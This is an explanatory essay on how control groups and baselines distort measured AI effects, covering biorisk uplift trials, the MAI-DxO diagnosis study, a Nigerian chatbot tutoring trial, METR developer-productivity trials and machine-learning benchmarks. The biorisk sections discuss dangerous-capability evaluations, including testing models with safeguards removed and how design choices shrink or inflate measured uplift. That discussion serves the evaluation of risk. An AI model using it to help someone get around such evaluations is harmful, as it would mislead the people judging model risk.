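An AI misuse trial tests whether access to a model would help someone do serious harm, by having volunteers attempt a written or laboratory stand-in for the real task. Its designers must decide what the control arm may use, who takes part, how long participants have, what they earn, and how strictly to keep the control arm from using AI. Some of these settings change only the control's score, C. Others also change the treatment arm's score, T, which makes their effect on the gain harder to predict.

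Published accounts often omit these settings. One of the 16 researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that developers' reports on new models make it hard to tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote an elaborate plan. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies, for proprietary or security reasons. The interviews provide little information about trials inside AI companies, because only one of the 16 researchers worked for one.

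### What counts as the internet

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe their control in unusual detail. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model a virology workflow. They randomly assigned 77 to a treatment arm, which could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a control arm, which could use only the internet. The control arm's resources included search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube. The team set up the network and the laptops it handed out to block every AI tool it knew of, including the AI summaries above search results.

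Blocking AI summaries in web search makes the measured gain larger if the summaries would have helped the control group. In the circuit-board trial, the control group scored 40% with web search, and the gain was 20 points. If AI summaries raised the control score to 45%, the gain would drop to 15 points. If a report mentions only "internet access", readers can't tell whether the summaries were blocked.

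*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, calls for developers to state what resources people in a human comparison group could use. Its sample wording gives such a group "unrestricted internet access, excluding AI assistance tools". This doesn't specify whether a search engine's AI summary counts as an assistance tool, or whether participants may read web pages written by AI. A firewall can block the summaries, but it can't detect every page that came from a chatbot. A good AI-written tutorial would strengthen the control, while a bad one might weaken it by wasting people's time.

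*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) barred control participants from using language models for its computer-based biology tasks but allowed standard internet search. Unless someone turns off AI summaries, these two rules can conflict, because a search results page may show text written by a language model.

A trial can also restrict help from other people. Hong and colleagues wanted to simulate a novice working without outside help, so they let participants read online forums but not post on them, and blocked e-mail and messaging. These restrictions applied to both arms, but they probably hurt the control arm more and enlarged the gain, because the treatment arm could put its questions to a model instead. Restricting help this way is reasonable if the worry is about someone acting alone, but less so if it is about someone with knowledgeable friends.

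### Older and rival models

Letting the control arm use another AI model usually reduces the gain further. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the report that accompanied the model, describes a trial with both kinds of comparison. Biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult, previously published virology task. Six of them had only the internet, ten had an earlier model called Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. Graders used a 96-point rubric and counted critical failures of 18 possible kinds, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

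The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, about a third fewer than the 6.6 averaged by the group using its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reports that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, whose average score appears in a chart. *Section 2*, an independent online summary of the card, gives that average as 27% of the available points. If this reading of the chart is right, no group could have scored more than 3.7 times as high as the control.

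In an earlier trial, ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that the conditions differed, because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. With groups of ten, chance could also explain the difference. But the choice of baseline still changes the measured gain from Mythos Preview, which is 1.3 fewer failures compared with the Opus 4.5 group and 2.3 fewer compared with the Opus 4.6 group.

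Anthropic avoided this problem by defining a notable result as an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures in the group with the model. Changing the control can't affect whether a result meets this criterion, but a group of very good biologists might meet it without any help from AI.

### Knowledge of the subject and of AI

Random assignment gives both arms similar people, so recruiting more knowledgeable volunteers raises C and usually T too, but it is less clear whether the gap between them grows. Anthropic reports that several of the experts who probed Mythos Preview for dangerous abilities concluded that it helps most where the user knows least, although one warned that people may simply miss errors outside their own field. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of the model on scientific tasks. Both can be true,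 because a beginner may gain more on a task that needs only basic competence, while an expert may gain more on one that beginners can't do even with help.

The difficulty of the task therefore matters as much as the people. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people and fairly basic tasks. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, and the pilot showed no uplift. When C is already high, even an excellent model can't add much. If the task is so hard that almost everyone fails, both scores are near zero and the difference is again small.

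Researchers running misuse trials also can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals instead. Paskov and colleagues point out that these substitutes have different motives and constraints from an attacker's. A developer who chooses such volunteers because they are available could still get a misleading control score.

Skill with AI, unlike knowledge of biology, should affect only the treatment arm. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about it. Recruiting people who are poor at using AI therefore shrinks the measured gain without changing the control arm's results. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to arms, which at least set a common minimum. On the one task where they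 could check, they found no clear sign that prior experience with such models changed the effect, though the trial was too small to rule this out.

A study can also compare people with themselves. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ten participants without a scientific background alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it. This design cancels differences in ability between participants, which is valuable with so few people. But people may use what they learned from the model in later tasks without it, which would raise C and make the model look less useful.

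### Time, pay and effort

More time usually raises scores in both arms. If a model mainly makes people faster, a short deadline will exaggerate its value. Suppose 40% of people with the model find a fault in a circuit board within an hour, compared with 15% of people with web search, and within a day the figures are 70% and 65%. The gain falls from 25 points to 5. On a long and difficult task, a short deadline can instead understate the model's value, because it stops both arms before anyone has finished.

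A fair deadline depends on how long a real attacker would persist. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) argue that trials may underestimate uplift because they are much shorter than a real attempt and their participants are less determined. They also note that a trial may overestimate uplift if the task is too simple or if the trial supplies equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain.

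Pay affects how hard people try. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly motivated group can produce an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Their warning is about tests that compare a model's own score with a human score, but it probably applies to uplift trials too. Low pay reduces effort in both arms, but it would lower the control arm's scores more, because someone with a model can submit its answer with little work, while someone with only a search engine has to read and think. Well-designed rewards for good results would reduce this problem, though Paskov and colleagues note that they may also tempt the control arm to cheat.

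People in the control arm may become discouraged because they didn't get the model. Over the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, people in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them, but their ratings of their own effort and frustration stayed close to those of the treatment arm. In each arm, 64 people attended enough sessions to count as having completed the study. Discouragement therefore seems not to have distorted this trial much, but participants received hourly pay and a completion bonus, and people in a trial that paid less might react differently.

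### When the control arm uses AI anyway

Contamination is the use of AI by people in the control arm. A patient in a drug trial's control group can rarely get hold of the drug, as one researcher told Paskov and colleagues, but anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Suppose a fraction q of the control arm does so, and that these people perform as well as the treatment arm. The measured difference is then

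(1 − q)(T − C)

where C is what the control arm would have scored without cheating. In the circuit-board trial, if a quarter of the web-search arm secretly uses the model, its score rises from 40% to 45% and the gain drops from 20 points to 15. Weak enforcement therefore helps anyone who wants a small gain, without any change to the written design.

Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested limiting this by monitoring the control arm's use of AI, blocking websites, keeping the arms apart, and offering an "amnesty" after the study, in which people can admit to cheating without losing pay or facing any other penalty. Keeping the arms apart also prevents spillover, in which treatment participants pass the model's answers to the control arm.

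Hong and colleagues put the arms in separate rooms and forbade participants to study the tasks at home. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm admitted using AI occasionally, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Others may have lied in the survey, but cheating would have had to be common to matter much. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the treatment arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control arm, a difference of 13.5 points. If one in five control participants had cheated and succeeded as often as the treatment arm, the true difference would have been about 17 points.

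### Getting too little out of the model

A trial can also show a small gain because of poor elicitation, meaning that people in the treatment arm don't get the model's best performance. Suppose a fraction p of the treatment arm ignores the model and performs like the control arm, while a fraction q of the control arm cheats by using the model. The measured difference is then (1 − p − q)(T − C), where T is the average score with the model and C is the average score without it. If 20% ignore the model and 25% cheat, a true gain of 20 points is measured as 11.

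Elicitation can be weak for less obvious reasons, such as a model that refuses to answer, a short message limit or a lack of practice. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a public model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was still designing its experiment, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Developers can avoid refusals by testing a model with its safeguards removed, as Anthropic did in the Mythos Preview trial.

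Hong and colleagues also turned the safety classifiers off, but 40% of their treatment arm never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, even though much of the work involved judging things by eye. More use might not have helped, since heavy users of the models did no better on the cell culture task than light users. Hong and colleagues still advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

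Like a strong control, weak elicitation suits a developer that would rather find a small gain, an incentive that Ho and Berg also point out. A strong control raises C, while weak elicitation lowers T. Readers can't tell from the ratio alone which score changed, but they may be able to if they have both scores and a comparable earlier trial.

### A null result in the laboratory

The main outcome for Hong and colleagues was completion of the three tasks at the centre of the workflow. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (T/C) was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models might have cut people's chances of completing the tasks to about a quarter or more than doubled them.

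So few people finished that a few more or fewer successes could have changed the result. If two control participants had succeeded instead of five, the ratio would have been about 2, and the press might have reported that AI doubles a novice's chances. The team chose the trial's size expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

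After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. For 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, the share of people who reached the step was larger with AI than without it. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

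Under the trial's conditions, these results make a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices unlikely, but they are compatible with a moderate one. Reporting only that the main outcome showed "no significant difference" would therefore be a poor summary of the trial. A newer model, or people with more practice, could produce a different result. The treatment arm also changed during the study, because participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when these came out in the final weeks.

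### One trial under different controls

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reports the small trial described earlier, which had eight to ten participants per group. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and two other groups also had either Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% (an uplift of 1.70 times) and the Opus 4 group 63% (2.53 times). Every plan contained critical failures.

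Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the highest uplift at which it considered the risk acceptable. It considered the risk significantly higher if uplift reached 5 times or the score rose by 80 percentage points. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but so close that Anthropic said it could not rule out the need for its stronger safeguards, AI Safety Level 3. It then applied them, based on this trial and several other tests.

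The table shows how the result for Opus 4 would have changed with a different control if its group had still scored 63%.

| Control | C | T − C | T/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only, with a score 5 points lower | 20% | 43 points | 3.15 |
| Internet only, as measured | 25% | 38 points | 2.53 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 38% | about 25 points | about 1.65 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 21 points | 1.50 |

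The first row crosses the cut-off of 2.8. A control score of 22.5% would have reached it, and a shorter deadline, less motivated participants or luck could easily have lowered the score by that much. The card gives the control score as 25% ± 13%. If the 13 points are the standard deviation between participants, the standard error for a group of this size is between 4 and 5 points, and a control score one standard error lower would have put Opus 4 at about 3 times the control score.

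The last two rows use models that Anthropic had already tested or was releasing at the same time. Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.53 times for Sonnet 3.7 in an earlier round, which implies a score of about 38% if the control was the same. The Sonnet 4 group took part alongside the Opus 4 group but used an early version of the model, probably weaker than the final one. Against either control, Opus 4 would have looked comfortably safe by the same cut-offs. But Anthropic chose those cut-offs for a comparison with the internet, so anyone who changed the control would also have to justify new cut-offs.

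A separate problem is that no model, however dangerous, could have reached the upper cut-off if the maximum score was 100%. Ho and Berg point out that with a control score of 25%, an uplift of 5 times would require a score of 125%. If the cut-off is instead read as a rise of 80 points, it would require 105%. The two readings agree only when the control scores 20% and the treatment arm scores 100%, so Anthropic may have expected a lower control score than it got. Ho and Berg also criticise the lack of a published rubric or scoring range, though they still think the stronger safeguards were largely justified.

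None of this suggests that Anthropic picked its control to make Opus 4 look safe. The internet-only control produced a much larger gain than a control with one of Anthropic's earlier models would have, and the company treated a result below its cut-off as a reason for caution.

### Controls that exist only in a grader's judgement

Some later exercises had no control group. Anthropic gave ten biologists access to Mythos Preview and asked them to devise credible catastrophic scenarios, then had outside experts judge how much the model had contributed. In a separate exercise, experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Each expert had to imagine what a person without the model would have achieved. An expert who underestimates what a search engine can find will give the model too much credit, and nobody can check for this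 error because no control score was measured.

In an exercise described in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, six two-person teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, worked on a crop-protection problem for 16 hours. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. Assuming eight-hour days and teams of the same size, the average implies a speed-up of 36 times, the lowest estimate 20 times and the highest about 48 times. All of that variation comes from the control, which is the graders' estimate, because the 16 hours is the same in each calculation.

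Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every team had the model. To show that the model removed an advantage, the exercise would also have needed teams without AI, and the teams with specialists would have had to do better among those.

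The same card reports that non-experts in a chemistry exercise got significant uplift compared with an internet-only control group. In another exercise, five three-person teams tried to construct a catastrophic biological scenario. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Self-reported uplift is weaker evidence than a measured difference. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with AI came to see it as less helpful over the weeks, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

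### Is the internet alone a fair control?

Anthropic chose an internet-only control because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative, and there are other good reasons to use one. It lets a trial measure what AI adds as a whole, which matters to someone who wants to know how dangerous the world is becoming. It also let Anthropic place the results for Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on one scale. And because an internet-only control is usually weaker than one with AI, a trial that uses it tends to err by overestimating uplift, which is the safer mistake when the possible harm is a catastrophe.

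The main objection to an internet-only control is that the internet without AI is no longer the most accessible alternative. Hong and colleagues needed firewalls and special laptops to create it. An attacker who can't use a new model will probably use an older one, or one from another company, so an internet-only control overstates the effect of releasing that particular model. This control may also not match a developer's stated point of comparison. Anthropic says it measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, which included chatbots. The mismatch may be small, since a 2023 experiment cited by Anthropic found no significant difference between attack plans written with language models and those written with the internet alone.

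A trial can include both controls to answer both questions, as the Mythos Preview trial did. But detecting the smaller gain over another model takes far more people, as in the circuit-board trial. Groups of ten can reveal only very large differences, so a developer that runs trials of that size has a practical reason to prefer the internet-only control, whatever result it hopes for.

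## Weak comparison groups in claims of AI benefit

A weak control may be the cautious choice in a safety test, but in a claim that AI is useful it flatters the product.

### Doctors without search or colleagues

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult medical cases. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) called this rate "more than four times higher" than that of a group of experienced physicians.

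*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called MAI-DxO on 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. MAI-DxO makes a language model play five doctors who debate each case. For example, one ranks the likely diseases and another looks for evidence against the leading candidate. Each case begins with a few sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system being tested can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, which has the full case file, supplies only the findings requested.

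Twenty-one physicians from the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, attempted an average of 36 of the 56 most recent cases each. Their average accuracy was 19.9%. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model, scored 85.5% in its most accurate configuration, 4.3 times as high. MAI-DxO's score covers all 304 cases, but this difference doesn't seem to have favoured it, since AI systems tended to do better on the 56 most recent. None of the physicians used MAI-DxO, so the study doesn't measure uplift.

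The physicians worked without search engines, language models, textbooks or colleagues. All were generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study period, and the physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

Nori and colleagues give two main reasons for banning outside resources. The cases are online, so a search could turn up the published answer, and some search engines show AI summaries that might contain hints. They wanted to measure what the doctors could do themselves. King and Nori similarly say the restriction enables "a fair comparison to raw human performance".

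A doctor who looks up the published answer hasn't diagnosed anything, so Microsoft had good reason to prevent that, but not to impose such a broad restriction. It could have given the doctors an offline library of textbooks and guidelines that predated the cases, or let them consult a colleague who hadn't read the cases. The appeal to raw performance is a weaker justification, because a language model learns from an enormous amount of text, probably including much of the medical literature. Banning books therefore handicaps the doctors more than the model.

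A news article, The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, questioned the claim and listed what the doctors had to do without. According to another, *Microsoft Says Its AI Medical Tool is 4x Better Than Doctors*, the restriction makes it unclear how well the system would compete with doctors in real practice. Nori and colleagues concede much of this, calling their measurement of the physicians a first-order approximation and asking whether researchers should compare such systems with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams.

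Nobody measured how the same doctors would have done with their usual resources. If they had scored 40%, MAI-DxO's score would be 2.1 times theirs instead of 4.3 times, and its lead would be 46 points instead of 66. If they had scored 60%, its score would be 1.4 times theirs and its lead 26 points. MAI-DxO would still be ahead in both cases, so restricting the doctors' resources casts more doubt on the size of its advantage than on whether it has one.

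The paper also contains a much stronger control, the o3 model by itself with a simple prompt, which scored 78.6%. MAI-DxO's 85.5% is a gain of 7 points over that, or a ratio of 1.09. Most of the accuracy advantage over the doctors therefore came from a model that already existed, and Microsoft's own contribution was modest.

Its effect on cost was larger. One configuration scored 81.9% while spending $4,735 per case on tests and visits, compared with $7,850 for o3 alone. The most accurate configuration, however, spent $7,184, more than twice the physicians' $2,963. A cheaper one beat the physicians on both measures, with 79.9% accuracy at about $2,400. Readers of the announcement could easily assume that the 85% and the saving over physicians came from the same configuration.

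### Extra lessons compared with no extra lessons

The doctors at least attempted the same cases as the AI. In some trials, the control group receives nothing, so the measured gain also includes the effects of anything else that came with the AI.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti et al., 2025) reports a World Bank trial of this kind in Benin City, Nigeria. The researchers invited first-year senior secondary students at nine public schools to sign up for after-school English lessons, then chose among the volunteers by lottery. The winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in June and July 2024, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Teachers supplied an opening prompt for each session and kept the students on task. The other volunteers continued with their ordinary classes.

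On a test at the end, the lottery winners scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English, enough to move a student in the middle of the class ahead of about 59% of it. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's own English exam, which covered far more than the six weeks of sessions.

The winners attended 72% of the sessions on average, or about 13 extra hours of English. To isolate the effect of the chatbot, the trial would have needed another group with the same sessions, teachers and topics but no chatbot. We can't tell from the trial whether that group would have gained 0.10 standard deviations, which would make the chatbot's share of the 0.24 equal to 0.14, or the full 0.24, which would mean the chatbot added nothing.

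De Simone and colleagues attribute the result to the program as a whole, including the chatbot, the teachers' guidance and the prompts. They argue that extra time with teachers can't be the only cause, because earlier research found that human tutoring has little effect unless it is one-to-one or in small groups, and these sessions had about 30 students. They also cite a comparison of studies from El Salvador and China, which suggests that extra teaching time is unlikely to be the main reason computer-based lessons work in countries like Nigeria.

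These arguments make a pure time effect less likely, but they leave its size unknown. The tutoring argument is about attention from a teacher, but the students also spent 13 more hours practising English, which can help even without much attention from anyone. De Simone and colleagues recommend that future trials add an arm with one-to-one tutoring by teachers, as well as other arms that would separate the effect of extra time from that of the chatbot.

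Press coverage was less careful. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reported that students can make years' worth of progress in weeks with the help of AI. The paper equates the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, a figure that also depends on how much students normally learn in a year. If 0.24 standard deviations equal 1.5 years, an ordinary year at a Nigerian school adds only about 0.16. In a school system where a year adds 0.32, the same gain would be worth nine months. De Simone and colleagues make a similar adjustment and arrive at 0.3 years of high-quality schooling if the effect lasts one year, or 0.9 if it lasts until the students leave school.

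The upper figure of two years comes from a gain of 0.31 standard deviations in the total test score. The test included questions about AI and digital skills, which clearly favored students who had just spent six weeks using a chatbot.

Other problems probably made the measured gain too small. Some teachers let control students into the sessions, especially in the first weeks, and students in the two arms attended the same schools and could share what they learned. Misuse trials have the same contamination problem. Dropout could have biased the result in either direction, because 64% of the treatment arm but only 50% of the control arm took the final test. De Simone and colleagues used a standard method to bound the effect of unequal dropout, and the gain remained positive and significant.

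The calculations appear sound. San Martin and Sajid (2025), in a World Bank review also titled *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, reran the code and reproduced every table and figure. Rerunning the code can confirm the size of the difference between the two arms, but not how much of it came from AI.

### Imagining the work without AI

Like Anthropic's crop-protection exercise, many claims about time saved with AI rely on an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimate often comes from the people who did the work.

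METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared beliefs of this kind with measured times in a trial that is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested tools from early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks that they wanted to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI allowed. When AI was not allowed, they could use search engines but no generative tools, not even autocomplete that used a language model. They completed 246 tasks.

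The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks on which they could use AI actually took 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI and therefore about 71 minutes with it. Programmers who know that they spent 71 minutes and believe that AI saved them 20% must imagine that the task would otherwise have taken 89 minutes. Their imagined control is almost 50% slower than the real one. (Some of the error may instead come from misremembering the time with AI.)

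Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown, since these programmers knew their large, mature projects unusually well. The size of the overestimate may not generalise either. As far as METR knows, no other study has compared a survey with an experiment on the same people with the same measure.

Even people who imagined the control perfectly could overstate the benefit of AI, because AI changes which tasks they choose to do. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends eight hours a day writing documents and changing code. A document takes an hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so the engineer does best to spend four hours on each kind of work.

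Without AI, the engineer produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change in an 8-hour day. With AI, the engineer produces 4 documents and 4 code changes, which would have taken 24 hours without it, so a reported speed-up of 3 is accurate. But the value of the work rises only 2.2 times, from √(4 × 0.8), or 1.8, to √(4 × 4), or 4. The speed-up is larger because it counts the 20 hours that the four code changes would have taken without AI, and the engineer would never have spent that long on them.

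The opposite error is to consider only the old mix of work. The old mix took eight hours and now takes 4.8, a speed-up of 1.7, but this figure leaves out the benefit of switching to tasks that AI has made faster. METR shows that the true gain in value lies between the two speed-ups, as long as people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. People often don't know this, so in practice the gain can fall outside that range.

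METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the results fit this pattern. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined the seven respondents who gave at least two estimates of 10 times or more. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR e-mailed took part, so the sample may not be typical.

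Having someone else estimate the control doesn't solve the problem of changed tasks. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of seven staff members' work with an AI coding tool and estimated that they finished those tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without it. It treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain. Epoch AI had language models judge how long engineers' output would have taken without AI, and also calls the result an upper bound. The same caution applies to the staff surveys that some AI companies use to judge whether AI is speeding up their own research.

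### When people won't work without AI

The remedy is to measure a real control, which has become harder as programmers have come to rely on AI. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. As before, the programmers proposed their own tasks, more than 800 in total, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one.

In a February update, METR (2026) reported that the ten returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect, and METR considers both unreliable, mainly because of which programmers and tasks were missing from the trial.

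More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20 hours. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

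Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to nine hours each and the other five to two hours each, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. The programmer is unwilling to do the second group without AI, so submits only one task from it, along with all five from the first. These six tasks would take 60 hours without AI and 47 with it, a saving of 22%. METR could assign the six tasks at random and still find less than half the true saving, because four of the five tasks on which AI helps most never entered the trial.

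Some programmers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This can bias even the comparison between submitted tasks. If people abandon the slowest tasks, the control's average time will be too short and AI will appear to save less time than it does. METR considers this problem less severe than the missing people and tasks. METR also had trouble measuring time, because some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

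METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true saving. This is reasonable, but it depends on programmers being able to tell which tasks AI would speed up most. The first trial showed that they could be badly wrong about the average saving. If they were equally bad at comparing tasks, withholding some tasks from the study would shrink the sample without making the measured saving much too small.

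METR believes that AI probably speeds programmers up more in early 2026 than it did in early 2025, but it bases this partly on conversations with participants and calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. It is now considering other designs. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the control condition. Assigning the same fixed tasks to everyone would stop people from holding tasks back, but those tasks may not resemble their normal work. Assigning each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also make people less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

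### Which question each comparison answers

The Microsoft study measures how well generalists can diagnose rare, difficult cases from memory, usually within minutes. This is useful for comparing human and machine reasoning, but a hospital considering buying the system should compare it with doctors who can use their usual books and consult colleagues and specialists. Nori and colleagues suggest that the system could be especially valuable in remote or poorly equipped clinics. Doctors there do have less support, but a clinic with the internet connection needed to run the system could probably also use a search engine.

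If an education ministry in Nigeria would otherwise offer no after-school lessons, a control group that receives nothing is the right comparison. The ministry can weigh the full gain of 0.24 standard deviations against the pilot's cost of about $48 per student, regardless of how much of the gain came from the chatbot. A ministry choosing between lessons with a chatbot and ordinary extra lessons needs a trial that compares those two.

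An estimate of how long today's work would take without AI is useful to a firm that has promised clients specific work and might lose access to its AI tools, because it would then have to do that same work without them. A firm deciding how much to pay for the tools should instead estimate how much value its staff would produce without them if staff could choose their tasks again. METR's second trial measures only how much time AI saves on work that programmers are still willing to do without it. That could help a team that uses AI occasionally, but it reveals little about the programmers who use AI most.

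## Weak and altered baselines in automated benchmarks

An automated benchmark runs programs or AI models on a fixed set of tasks and scores them by rule. The baseline is another program, an earlier model or a piece of starting code, so there are no volunteers who can refuse to work without AI. Rerunning the baseline often takes few resources, but the person who sets it up is usually the one who invented the method it is compared with.

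### Tuning one side more than the other

Most machine-learning methods have settings that the user must choose, and a bad choice can make a good method perform badly. Suppose two equally good methods each score 70% on average across reasonable settings, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher tries ten settings for the new method, keeps the best, and runs the old method once. The best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so on average the new method scores about 73% and the old one 70%. If the researcher had tried four settings for the old method, the average gap would have been about 1 point, and with ten it would have been zero.

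This problem differs from picking a control that scored low by luck. The settings affect performance, so anyone who repeats the experiment with the same settings will find the same false 3-point advantage. A larger test set would only make it look more certain.

The old method used as the baseline may also be an outdated version. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares AI-written programs for graphics chips with an earlier collection from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both report speed-ups over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, but Sakana AI used version 2.5.1 and the newer paper used a pre-release of 2.10. The paper uses Sakana AI's published speed-ups unadjusted and warns that the change of version can affect PyTorch's own speed. If the newer PyTorch were 1.2 times as fast as the older one, a program twice as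 fast as the newer version would be 2.4 times as fast as the older version, so a speed-up over PyTorch means little without a version number.

Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, point out that researchers usually choose which competing models to rescore alongside their own, unless the field has an obvious leader. Researchers can also choose which benchmarks to report. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, reviewed 121 papers from the 2017 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Only 55% reported a result for a state-of-the-art baseline, and 3% made a formal statistical comparison with any baseline. Those papers are nine years old, but later reviews have found weak baselines in papers that did include a competitor.

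### Solving fluid equations

Engineers simulate the flow of air and water by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity change over space and time. Standard programs divide space into a grid and calculate the flow step by step. They are accurate but can be slow, so many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the answer faster.

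McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked whether these comparisons were fair. They set two rules:

- Compare the two methods at equal accuracy or at equal running time.
- Compare with a standard method that is efficient for the equation in question.

The first rule matters because a standard program can trade accuracy for speed. On a two-dimensional problem, an 8-by-8 grid has one sixty-fourth as many cells as a 64-by-64 grid, and the program can often take time steps eight times as long, so it does about 512 times less work. Someone who compared the two runs on speed alone could mistake the coarser grid for a 512-fold improvement. Researchers often make this kind of comparison without noticing, because they train the neural network on the output of a very accurate program and then time the network against that same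 program.

The second rule is about which baseline to choose. Standard methods for solving the same equation can differ in speed by orders of magnitude, and even specialists find it hard to predict which will be fastest on a given problem.

McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers that compared the speed of a neural network and a standard method on a fluid-related equation, and 76 of them claimed that the network was faster. Of these 76, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 passed. When they were unsure whether a paper had followed a rule, McGreivy and Hakim generally gave it the benefit of the doubt. The papers that passed tended to claim smaller improvements than those that failed.

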